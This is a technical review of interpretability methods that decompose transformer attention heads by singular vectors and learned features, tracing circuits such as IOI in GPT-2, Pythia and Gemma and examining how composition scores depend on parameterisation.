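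| A | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.3 |

B appears to matter twice as much as A when all three directions are used, but with only the kept direction, A supplies 93% of the contribution and gets the only edge. Multiplying out the logit confirms that the second result is better. A's output raises the logit by 10, while B's output lowers it by 3.7 because B writes mostly along u_0, where the attended token has a negative projection.

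The contribution is still an estimate because it leaves out how far the attended token projects onto each v_k. Two kept directions with equal singular values therefore count equally, even if one has a much larger effect on the logit.

### Which directions each head uses

Franco and Crovella ran the method on 256 IOI prompts. When a head attended strongly to a token, it tended to use the same directions across prompts. S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six, name mover 9.9 a larger set, previous-token head 4.11 mainly one, and duplicate-token head 3.0 a broad range. When these heads were not attending strongly to anything, they used a small, consistent set of quite different directions. Heads also used few directions on 256 extracts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, so the sparsity isn't specific to IOI prompts.

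These results for heads 4.11 and 3.0 are almost the reverse of what Merullo and colleagues found for the same heads' outputs. Head 4.11 can attend to the preceding token using one direction, but when they compared its output with the keys of induction head 5.5, no single component stood out. Head 3.0 has to compare whole tokens to detect a duplicate, but two of its write directions seem to be enough to mark a duplicate. A head can therefore be sparse in how it selects a token without being sparse in what it writes, and vice versa.

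The kept directions can also have a recognisable meaning. Franco and Crovella took the 12 key-side directions that head 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's residual vector lay in the subspace those directions span. This measure cleanly separated names from other words.

### The traced circuit

The trace started from the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and broadly agreed with the IOI circuit, including the tokens at which one head passes a signal to another. When Franco and Crovella used whole residual vectors instead of only the kept directions, their graph lacked most of the known heads.

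The comparison with the known IOI circuit used only the edges that appeared in the trace more than 170 times over the 256 prompts. These edges involve 21 heads, of which 11 belong to the circuit. Only 16 of the circuit's heads could have appeared, because the backup and negative name movers don't feed into the starting heads. The precision is therefore 0.52 (11/21) and the recall 0.69 (11/16).

These figures slightly overstate the method's performance if they include the three name movers, which the researchers supplied at the start. Without those, 8 of the 18 heads the trace returned were among the 13 known heads, for a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.62. Picking 18 earlier heads at random would find about two known heads. The method recovers much of the circuit, but the researchers had to specify where the circuit ends.

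Some of the extra heads may belong to the circuit but have been missed by path patching. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds into 4.11 and 8.6. Removing its outgoing signals affected the model's performance on the task. Head 4.3 attends to the preposition at the end of the prompt and the word before it. The trace also shows where the name movers' keys get their information about the correct name, which Wang and colleagues had not identified. Much of this happens very early in the model. In layers 7 to 9, a network of parallel routes connects S-inhibition heads and name movers, which helps explain why removing one head often has little effect.

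Franco and Crovella tested individual edges by subtracting the signal, meaning the part of the earlier head's output that lies in the kept subspace. They removed it either from the earlier head's output, where any later component could have read it (a global ablation), or only from the input of one later head (a local ablation). Nearly all the ablations they tested made the model worse at IOI, and adding the signal a second time generally made it better. Local interventions changed the residual vector only slightly, usually leaving its cosine similarity with the original above 0.999.

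Head 9.6 was an exception. Local ablations of its incoming signals reduced its attention as expected, but the model then favored the correct name more strongly. Global ablations of the same signals had the usual harmful effect. An edge can therefore correctly identify what drives a head's attention without showing whether that attention helps with the task.

### Relative attention

The 2024 method explains a raw logit, but the softmax output depends only on differences between logits. Adding 10 to every token's logit changes the terms the method has to explain but leaves the attention weights unchanged.

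Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore replaced the logit with relative attention. If a token can attend to n tokens, including itself, its relative attention to token j is

```
r_ij = s_ij − (1/(n − 1)) × (sum of s_im over all m other than j)
```

This is the logit of token j minus the mean logit of its competitors. A constant added to every logit cancels. The formula is also linear in the logits, so it splits over singular vectors just as they do:

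```
r_ij = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · (x_j − mean of the other x_m))
```

A direction now counts only if it distinguishes the attended token from the average of the others. In the three-term example, suppose there are two competing tokens, whose terms have the means shown here:

| k | Attended token | Mean of competitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
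| 2 | 1.5 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 11.5 | 7.5 | 4 |

The term with index 1 supplied almost all of this token's logit, but it also supplied almost all of the competing tokens' logits. The preference for this token comes from the term with index 2. Head A wrote nothing along u_2 and head B wrote 1, so the edge should come from B rather than A. The edge changes only because the comparison did, since the weights and the attending token are the same as before.

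In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the poster for the 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella state that if a token's softmax attention weight is greater than 1/n, its relative attention is positive. A weight above 1/n means that the exponential of the token's logit exceeds the mean exponential of its competitors' logits. That mean is at least as large as the exponential of their mean logit, so the token's logit also exceeds their mean logit.

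The reverse does not hold. With scaled logits of 1, 3 and −3, the first token has a relative attention of 1 but receives only 12% of the attention, while the second receives 88%. Relative attention gives every other token equal weight, whereas the softmax depends mostly on the tokens with the largest logits. Relative attention is a convenient linear substitute for the softmax, but it can misrepresent how attention is split between the two leading tokens.

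### The 2025 method and its excess components

The 2025 paper frames the search as a counterfactual problem. Given a head that attends to a token, the goal is to find the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. The method approximates this by choosing the fewest singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention, and then the fewest earlier components whose contributions add up to it.

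Franco and Crovella report that the resulting subspaces have very few dimensions and that the circuits match known ones about as well as circuits found by existing methods. Intervening on the signals changed the model's performance but barely changed the residual vectors. Besides GPT-2, they tested models including Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

However, the circuits were larger than necessary. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the linear substitute for the softmax had added spurious components. The 2025 method had also selected directions and earlier components separately, so it could include combinations that had little effect. The 2026 method estimates how much every pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction affects the actual attention weight, and removes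 the most important pairings until the weight falls below a threshold.

They ran both methods on IOI, the greater-than task and the pronoun task. On IOI the average graphs had these sizes:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, 2026 method | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

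GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so a head presumably appears in the graphs once for each pair of tokens it connects. Most signals in the smaller graphs use a single singular direction. This is good evidence that a few directions are enough to maintain a head's attention, but the search doesn't find everything that contributes, because it stops as soon as the attention weight drops below the threshold.

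Tracing each prompt separately also showed that the signals vary within one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on which of the two names came first. Head 9.9 appeared in both groups, but the signals it received at the last token had a negative cosine similarity between them. Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms, one that identifies the second item in a pair and one that relies on more general structural cues.

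Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Merullo and colleagues found that the S-inhibition signal reverses sign when the name to avoid changes position, which alone would produce a negative cosine. Under either explanation, the weights are the same for both groups of prompts, so an alignment score that uses absolute cosines would give the link between the heads the same value for both.

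### Attention sinks and shared directions

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has no useful information to move. The 2024 trace therefore left out all attention to the first token.

The 2025 work included it and found that the sinks are caused by what Franco and Crovella call control signals. In GPT-2 on the IOI task, these signals are in the attended token and act on the head's keys. In Gemma-2 2B, they are in the attending token and act on the head's queries. In their abstract, Franco and Crovella describe "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads".

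In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel give a compatible explanation for GPT-2-style models. They trace the sink to a learned query bias, the first-layer MLP's transformation of the position encoding, and structure in the key projection. A query bias adds the same vector to every query, so it can favor one kind of key regardless of the text. If the first-layer MLP gives the first position a distinctive vector that the key projection turns into such a key, every later token will attend there unless another position scores higher. They also found that none of the three components is essential, since architectures that lack any one of them still develop sinks.

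A direction that many heads read for this purpose could raise alignment scores throughout a model. Suppose 40 later heads share a key read direction that accounts for 20% of the squared singular values in each head's QK matrix. An earlier component that writes exactly along this direction will score at least √0.2 (about 0.45) against the keys of all 40 heads, compared with 0.036 for a random direction. If the component accounts for 5% of the squared singular values of its own head's OV matrix, the whole-head scores will be about 0.11, still three times the chance level.

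All 40 scores would reflect real alignment, and the earlier head might affect how strongly the later ones attend to the first token. But none of the scores would be evidence of a link that serves a particular task. In GPT-2, this alignment would mainly inflate K-composition, because the control signals there act on keys, while in Gemma-2 2B it would inflate Q-composition. This is a prediction from the geometry, and only measurements on trained heads would show how much of their overlap comes from sinks.

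One could remove the shared directions before computing the scores, or compare each score with the same component's average over many later heads. But an earlier head could write along a sink direction to switch a later head on or off for some task, and either correction would hide that link.

### Splitting the logit by learned features

Singular vectors are not the only way to divide an attention logit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, divide it by learned features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each residual vector as a sum of a few feature directions, on each layer of the model. If the features f are active with strengths a_f at the attending token and the features g with strengths b_g at the attended token, then

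```
s_ij = sum over f and g of a_f b_g (f^T W_QK g)  +  bias and error terms
```

They call these terms QK attributions. The error terms cover whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting the singular value decomposition shows how the two divisions are related:

```
f^T W_QK g = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · f)(v_k · g)
```

A pair of features interacts strongly if the query-side feature lies along some u_k and the key-side feature lies along the matching v_k. If each important feature had its own singular vector, the two methods would give nearly the same terms.

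| | Singular vectors | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | The head's own QK matrix | A separately trained network |
| Shared between heads in a layer | No | Yes |
| Terms in one logit | At most 64 in GPT-2 small | One for every pair of active features, plus bias and error |
| Unexplained remainder | None before filtering | Reconstruction error |

Learned features are convenient because they usually come with a description, while singular directions have to be interpreted afterwards. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals from their 2026 method, then tested statistically whether each description fitted strongly activating contexts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

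Kamath and colleagues applied QK attributions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that attend back to "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed this feature from only the keys of a selected 3 to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

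They probably needed to edit so many heads because other heads compensate for the edits. When the attention patterns of the remaining heads were held fixed, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough. This compensation also makes it harder to confirm a single link between two heads in a large model by intervening on it.

On a prompt containing "Aunt Mary Sue", a feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matched itself. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak, so the interaction has a rank of at least 2. A single pair of singular vectors would give strong cross terms whenever both matching pairs were strong.

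QK attributions explain raw logits, as the 2024 method does, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the competition between positions. Their method computes the terms for every position, including negative terms, but a person has to look through them to find what kept the head from attending elsewhere. Relative attention could also be applied to feature pairs, since it only requires subtracting the mean of the competing positions' terms.

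## 2026: When singular vectors match features

Methods that follow single components assume that a singular direction corresponds to a feature, which is a direction in the residual stream that represents something the model uses, such as whether a token is a name. This assumption may not hold, because the decomposition requires singular vectors to be perpendicular to one another, while features need not be. GPT-2 small probably has far more features than its 768 dimensions, which would force many of them to overlap.

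Take two overlapping features, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and a head with this QK matrix:

```
W_QK = [  1.00  −0.75  ]
       [ −0.75   2.125 ]
```

If each token consists of one feature, the logit is 1 when the two tokens have the same feature and 0 otherwise, so the head distinguishes the features perfectly. But its singular vectors are (0.45, −0.89) and (0.89, 0.45), which lie along the difference and the sum of the two features. Both features have a cosine of 0.89 with the sum, so neither singular vector corresponds to a single feature.

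In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella ask when this mixing does not happen. They want to explain why a singular vector should match any feature, and why several features that one head uses should be nearly perpendicular.

### A toy model with known features

The difficulty with real models is that nobody knows the true features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore trained a toy model in which the features are visible. It extends a small network from earlier research on superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The columns of a matrix X are the features, and a list a gives the strength of each feature in a token:

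```
token            r = X a
reconstruction   a' = ReLU(X^T r + b)       L_recon = ‖a − a'‖²
attention        logit_j = r^T W_QK s_j     L_attn  = cross-entropy with the target attention
total loss       L = L_recon + λ L_attn
```

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. The reconstruction loss pushes features apart, because overlapping features are easily confused when the model recovers their strengths. The attention loss trains the head to attend from token r to token s_j when the two tokens contain a chosen pair of features. Training adjusts the features and the QK matrix together.

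Without an attention head, 20 features in ten dimensions settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. The researchers then added a head that should attend when feature 0 is in the attending token and feature 1 is in the attended one. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, with feature 0 as the left singular vector and feature 1 as the right one. These two features had also become perpendicular to the other 18.

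### Why overlap tilts a singular vector

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a formula for the singular vectors when the features are fixed. Let X hold the features that can occur in attending tokens and Y those that can occur in attended tokens, and suppose that the head should respond only to x_1 paired with y_1. The trained QK matrix then has rank 1, with

```
u_0 ∝ (X X^T)^-1 x_1        v_0 ∝ (Y Y^T)^-1 y_1
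```

If features occur independently and equally often, X X^T is the covariance matrix of the tokens up to a constant factor. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks directions that many features share and stretches directions that few share. If the features are spread evenly, X X^T is a multiple of the identity matrix, and multiplying by its inverse changes only the length of x_1. The singular vectors are then exactly x_1 and y_1.

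The two overlapping features show what happens otherwise. Suppose that the head should now respond to x_1 alone:

```
X X^T = [ 1.36  0.48 ]      (X X^T)^-1 x_1 = (1, −0.75)
        [ 0.48  0.64 ]      scaled to length 1: u_0 = (0.8, −0.6)
```

The singular vector is tilted 37 degrees from x_1, away from x_2. This makes it perpendicular to x_2, so the head does not respond to that feature. If the head read along x_1 instead, a token with only x_2 would produce 60% of the full response.

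Because of the tilt, two heads can have only a moderate cosine even when the link between them works perfectly. If an earlier head writes exactly along x_1, its cosine with the later head's read direction is only 0.8, although the later head responds to x_1 as intended. If the two features had a cosine of 0.95 with each other, the cosine with the read direction would be 0.31. Multiplying u_0 by X X^T undoes the tilt and gives back the direction of x_1, but this requires the covariance of the features, which the weights don't contain.

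The proof assumes more than the theorem's informal statement suggests. It defines the target attention with a matrix already built from (X X^T)^-1 x_1 and (Y Y^T)^-1 y_1, and shows that training recovers only this matrix. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix gives a logit of 1 for the wanted pair and 0 for all others. The proof's matrix is the least-squares approximation to that rule, which makes it a sensible target, but the theorem doesn't show that a head trained on the rule itself would learn this matrix. The toy experiments use the rule itself, so they are better evidence on this point. Their features can also move until x_1 and y_1 are perpendicular to the rest, which makes the rule achievable.

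### Several features in one head

When a head responds to several pairs of features, its singular vectors match them only if the features on each side are perpendicular. For two pairs, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella prove that if the first pair already matches the singular vectors, a penalty on overlap makes the second key-side feature perpendicular to the first. The proof assumes that some perpendicular arrangement also has the lowest possible attention loss. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the training runs matter more than the proof here as well.

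One run had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to respond to 20 pairs of them. The target logits fell steadily from 26 for the most important pair to 7 for the least important. All 40 features in these pairs ended up aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target logits.

In a smaller run with four pairs, the left singular vector for the most important pair reached its final position around step 1,500 of 10,000. The next pair's vector kept moving until about step 4,000, after which its feature abruptly became perpendicular to the first. Alignment also appeared in models with 10 to 30 features, in heads of four to ten dimensions, and when λ varied by a factor of 100.

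In all these runs, each pair had a different target logit. If two pairs were equally important, their singular values could be equal. The individual singular vectors would then be arbitrary within a plane and might match neither feature. The results therefore support interpreting single directions mainly where a head's features differ in importance.

### How uneven GPT-2's features are

To estimate how far real features are from an even spread, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used sparse autoencoders trained on each layer of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. With N features in D dimensions, they wrote

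```
X X^T = (N/D)(I + E)
```

and measured the size of E by its largest stretch of any vector, ‖E‖, which is 0 for an even spread. It ranged from 10 to 55 across the layers. A value of 55 means that the features' squared projections onto the most heavily used direction add up to 56 times the average.

Theorem 2 limits the angle between the singular vector and the feature when the spread is nearly even. If ‖E‖ has the same value e on both sides of the head, the limit is

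```
sin(angle) < τ / (1 − τ)      with  τ = 4e² + 4e
```

Since a sine never exceeds 1, the limit is informative only for e below about 0.11. GPT-2's values are roughly 100 to 500 times larger, so the theorem does not explain alignment there.

The researchers therefore tested larger values in the toy model, with 20 fixed features in ten dimensions. They stretched the features along a random direction and trained only the head. At a value near the largest measured in GPT-2, the mean cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector was still above 0.75, and correcting for the tilt raised it considerably.

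The toy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the head had ten singular vectors in a ten-dimensional space. In that space, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.61, on average, with the closest of ten mutually perpendicular directions. For the 64 singular vectors of a head in GPT-2 small, the average is about 0.09. The toy result shows that some alignment remains under a strong imbalance, but it doesn't show how much to expect in GPT-2.

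### Sparse attention during training

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella couldn't compare singular vectors with true features in a real model, so they tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature matches a singular vector, then only a few singular vectors should account for that attention. They divided up relative attention, the logit of the attended token minus the mean logit of its competitors, and measured sparsity with

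```
S = (mean of |t_k|)² / (mean of t_k²)
```

where t_k is the contribution of the k-th pair of singular vectors. If all the contributions have the same size, S is 1. If only one of n contributions is nonzero, S is 1/n.

They applied this to versions of Pythia-160M saved throughout training, using one IOI prompt about Simon and Andrew and 12 heads that other researchers had linked to the task. S averaged over these heads fell during training, much as in the toy model. Individual heads varied, and some never became very sparse.

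A few large singular values could produce the same pattern without any alignment, because their terms would dominate regardless of the tokens' content. To check this, the researchers kept each head's singular values but randomly rotated its singular vectors. S no longer fell, so the pattern must depend on the directions of the singular vectors.

The rotation control shows that singular values alone don't explain the result, but it doesn't show what the singular vectors match. A random rotation removes their alignment with every pattern in the activations, including the main directions of variation, which *Small Singular Values Matter* found to overlap with singular vectors. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may match directions that many features share instead of matching individual features. They consider this unlikely for most singular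 vectors, since earlier studies could often interpret what these vectors respond to.

They also counted how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach the full relative attention. In the trained Pythia model, one to four singular vectors were typically enough. In GPT-2, the count varied between heads but was also small for most of those tested over 128 IOI prompts.

A small count doesn't guarantee that the remaining contributions are small. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3 and −4, which sum to 4. The first alone exceeds the sum, so the count is 1, even though the other two are almost as large. S is the better measure for this reason, and it is also the one the researchers tested against rotated vectors.

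### Strong effects from small singular values

In Pythia-160M, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from among the smallest singular values. This is possible because each contribution is a singular value multiplied by two projections, and large projections can make up for a small singular value. Here is a head with two pairs of singular vectors, with x̄ for the mean of the competing tokens:

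| k | σ_k | u_k · x_i | v_k · x_j | v_k · x̄ | Contribution to relative attention | Weight in the composition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1% |

The first pair of singular vectors adds 60 to the logit of the attended token and 60 to that of the average competing token, so the preference comes entirely from the second pair. But the composition score weights squared cosines by squared singular values, so it depends almost entirely on the first pair. An earlier component that writes exactly along u_0 would score 0.995 against this head's queries, and one along u_1 would score 0.10.

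Comparing single directions in both heads removes this weighting, but then every read direction counts equally, including any that the model never uses. Weighting the directions by how much they matter on real text requires activations as well as the model's parameters.

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, propose a weight of this kind. They multiply each singular value by the geometric mean of the variances of the tokens' projections onto the query and key read directions. If all tokens have the same projection onto the key read direction, the weight is 0, as it should be, because that pair of singular vectors cannot affect where the head attends.

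However, the weight is also 0 when all tokens have the same projection onto the query read direction, even though the pair can still affect attention. A constant query multiplied by varying keys raises some logits more than others, as the query bias does in GPT-2's attention sinks. The key-side variance would therefore be a safer guide to composition than the product of the query and key variances.

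It is still unclear how often small singular values matter in attention. The Pythia result concerns selected heads on one prompt. *Small Singular Values Matter* took the separate query, key and value matrices of trained transformers and removed their singular values a tenth at a time. The smaller values contributed to performance, but less so towards the bottom of the range. Matrices such as those of the MLP layers were the only ones where removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing values from the middle. Weighting by singular value may thus be reasonable on average, but it can miss the direction that matters for a particular head and text.

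### Crowded heads and write directions

The theorems assume that a head responds to fewer pairs of features than it has dimensions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also tested a five-dimensional head with up to ten pairs. The extra pairs, the least important ones, all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. Most of the other singular vectors still matched one feature each. The head could no longer distinguish the features that shared a vector, so it sometimes treated a feature from one pair as if it belonged to another.

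In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads of 8 or 16 dimensions to find a token that matched the current one on two known variables, each of which needed several dimensions. A head handled the variables' coordinates separately when both variables fitted into it, but when they didn't fit, coordinates of one variable interacted with coordinates of the other. The difference from the other toy model may arise because all the coordinates in this task were equally important, while the other model's pairs had a clear ranking.

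To find each variable's subspace, Lee and colleagues took the average product of queries and keys when the variable matched, subtracted the average when it differed, and applied the singular value decomposition to the difference rather than to the weights. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. The method also works in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but researchers must decide in advance which feature to look for. Comparing subspaces found this way with a head's singular vectors would test alignment in a real model more directly than measuring sparsity does.

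The theory covers only the QK matrix of a single head, which is the more serious gap for composition. It could justify treating query and key read directions as features, but a link also needs a write direction, which comes from another head's OV matrix. Suppose a head reads feature a and writes feature b, and also reads c and writes d. Its write directions match b and d only if b and d are perpendicular and the directions along which it reads a and c are also perpendicular. None of the three theorems implies that both conditions hold.

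The OV evidence is observational. *Beyond Components* describes separate directions in name mover 9.6 that distinguish meanings, mark important entities and respond to the start of a sequence. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the decomposition to the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and treats the singular vectors as the directions that heads read from and write to. Neither result explains why training would produce write directions that match features.

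### Learning components instead

If the perpendicular directions are the problem, one can give them up. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, learn components from the model's activations with a method they call Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition. Each component has a read direction v_c, a write direction u_c and a gate g_c that is 1 or 0. The weight matrix's output for an input x is approximately

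```
sum over c of g_c (v_c · x) u_c
```

A second network sets the gates. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes the residual stream as a few active features, each of which switches on one component. Training minimises the error in both the matrix's output and the reconstructed residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the researchers gave each weight matrix 6,144 components, of which about 32 are active on a typical token. The method doesn't require the components to be perpendicular, and they can't all be, because the matrix has only 768 dimensions on its smaller side.

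To find links, Cao and colleagues deliberately avoid using cosine similarity alone. They score an earlier component 1 and a later component 2 by

```
average over tokens of [ g_2 g_1 (v_1 · x) ]  ×  (u_1 · v_2)
```

The first factor measures how strongly component 1 writes when component 2 is active, and the second measures their alignment. Two aligned components that are never active together score 0. This addresses the problem with component 8.3.0, where a strong alignment had little effect on the task.

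But the average keeps the sign of the signal, and the S-inhibition signal changes sign when the names swap order, so its average could be close to 0 over a balanced set of prompts. This might not happen if a separate component is learned for each order. Otherwise, averaging the absolute value would be safer.

On one IOI prompt, the method recovered several known links. The components that mark repeated names in duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were among their heads' strongest contributors to two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6. A component of previous-token head 4.11 that marks a token after a name also contributed strongly to a component of head 5.5 with a similar meaning. Merullo and colleagues had found no outlier among the 64 singular components of 4.11 for composition with the keys of 5.5.

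These rankings compare components within heads that Cao and colleagues had selected from the known circuit, so they don't show that heads 3.0 and 5.5 would stand out in a search through all earlier heads. The researchers also removed a query component and a key component from head 8.6, which substantially reduced its attention to the repeated name. This confirms what the two components do inside head 8.6 but doesn't test the links from the earlier heads.

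Some of the learned components are also too general. Head 5.5 has one for a token that follows a name, but none specifically for a token that follows "John". Others seem to duplicate one another, and Cao and colleagues could not say how they differ. A component of the output matrix can read from several heads in a layer. The researchers assign it to a head if at least a quarter of the squared length of its read direction lies in that head's part of the matrix.

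The components seem to have recognisable meanings, even in larger models. A language model had to find the odd one out among five text extracts, four of which activated the same component. Its accuracy was 68% for an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, 62% for one in Gemma-2 2B and 57% for an attention output matrix in Qwen-3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Cao and colleagues compared these figures with those of other learned decompositions. They describe earlier methods based on singular vectors as "limited in interpretability" but didn't run the same test on singular vectors, so it is unclear how much more interpretable the learned components are. Training them took two billion tokens per model, whereas singular vectors can be computed from the weights alone.

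## How the scores depend on parameterisation and architecture

The singular vectors depend only on the weights, but many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model. If a score differs between these sets, it partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates rather than how the heads interact. Architecture also affects the scores, because many newer models lack a single QK matrix for each head, or share weights between heads.

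### Changes inside a head

Queries and keys affect the model only through their dot product. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A, one can therefore replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with A^-T W_K, where A^-T is the inverse of A's transpose. The QK matrix stays the same:

```
(A W_Q)^T (A^-T W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K
```

The query and key biases have to change in the same way. The value and output matrices have the same freedom.

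The composition score and the cosines between singular vectors start from the QK and OV matrices, so these changes do not affect them. The subspaces that a head reads from also stay the same, because the rows of A W_Q are combinations of the rows of W_Q and vice versa. Yamagiwa and colleagues rely on this for their projection kernel, which ranked heads from the IOI circuit above others more reliably than the composition score did in GPT-2 small. It compares the writer's whole write subspace with the reader's whole read subspace:

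```
projection kernel = sum over i and j of cos² θ_ij
```

The projection kernel is the sum in the squared composition score without the singular-value weights. It equals the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For two heads of GPT-2 small, the projection kernel ranges from 0 to 64. W_Q and the QK matrix give the same query subspace as long as W_K has full rank, so either can be used to compute the kernel.

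A score that multiplies W_O by W_Q alone does depend on A. Suppose that an earlier head writes along (1, 0, 0), and that the rows of W_Q are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0):

| A | Rows of A W_Q | ‖W_Q W_O‖ / (‖W_Q‖ ‖W_O‖) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Triples the first row | (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| Triples the second row | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) | 0.32 |

All three heads behave identically once W_K is adjusted to compensate. This simpler score can still be useful even though it depends on an arbitrary choice. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested it as a baseline, and on average it ranked IOI heads better than the composition score did in all three models they studied: GPT-2 small, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

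Training probably narrows the choice of how to split each singular value between W_O and W_V, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favors an equal split. Merullo and colleagues also split the values equally when they rebuilt the two matrices after deleting a component. With an equal split, the simpler score weights squared cosines by singular values rather than by squared singular values, so the strongest directions dominate it less.

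### Stretching the residual stream

Leaving normalisation aside for now, we can also change the coordinates of the residual stream by multiplying everything written to it by an invertible matrix S and having everything that reads from it undo this. A write direction u becomes S u, and a read direction r becomes S^-T r. Their dot product stays the same, so the later head receives the same signal, but their cosine can change because it also depends on their lengths, which S can change.

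Take the read direction (1, 0) and the write direction (1, 1)/√2, and let S double the second coordinate:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 1.41) |
| Read vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Signal transmitted | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Projection kernel | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A larger stretch brings the cosine arbitrarily close to 0, and shrinking the second coordinate brings it close to 1. A right angle is the only angle that every stretch leaves unchanged.

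Yamagiwa and colleagues criticise the composition score because inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two heads' matrices leaves the product unchanged but usually changes the norms in the denominator. The same criticism applies to their own measure, the projection kernel. They prove that rotating the stream does not affect it, but stretching the stream does, as the table shows.

A score can survive stretching if it measures lengths relative to how the residual vectors vary. Let C be the average of x x^T over the residual vectors x that the model produces. One such score is

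```
adjusted cosine = (r · u) / √( (r^T C r) (u^T C^-1 u) )
```

Stretching the stream turns C into S C S^T, and the changes cancel in the adjusted cosine. For the stretch in the table, if C is initially the identity, the adjusted cosine is 0.71 before and after.

The adjustment also removes the tilt that overlapping features cause. In the earlier example with two overlapping features, it raises the cosine from 0.8 to 1. But C has to be computed from activations, so the adjusted score no longer depends on the weights alone.

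### What normalisation rules out

Layer normalisation rules out most stretches in a real transformer. It divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which is proportional to the vector's length once the mean is zero. Stretches can change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. For example, doubling the second coordinate lengthens (3, 4) by a factor of 1.7 but (4, 3) by only 1.4. Later weights would have to compensate by a different amount for each token, which fixed weights can't do. Rotations preserve length, so rotations that also preserve the mean of the entries are still possible, and they do not change the scores.

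Layer normalisation still allows one kind of stretch, because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale after dividing by the standard deviation. Doubling the scale for one coordinate and halving the corresponding columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the model's outputs unchanged but moves the read directions computed from those matrices.

Weight preprocessing removes this ambiguity by moving the scale into the weights. If G is the diagonal matrix of scales and P is the matrix that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, then

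```
new W_Q = W_Q G P      new W_O = P W_O
```

W_K and W_V change in the same way as W_Q, the biases absorb the normalisation's learned shift, and the model's output stays the same. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, long made these changes by default when loading a model. The loading class it introduced in April 2026 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for preprocessing. Two studies of GPT-2 small may therefore compute their scores from different matrices without reporting it.

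To see how much this matters, Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition in GPT-2 small, before and after preprocessing:

| | Pairs in both lists, projection kernel | Pairs in both lists, composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | 19 | 1 |
| K-composition | 20 | 4 |
| V-composition | 18 | 11 |

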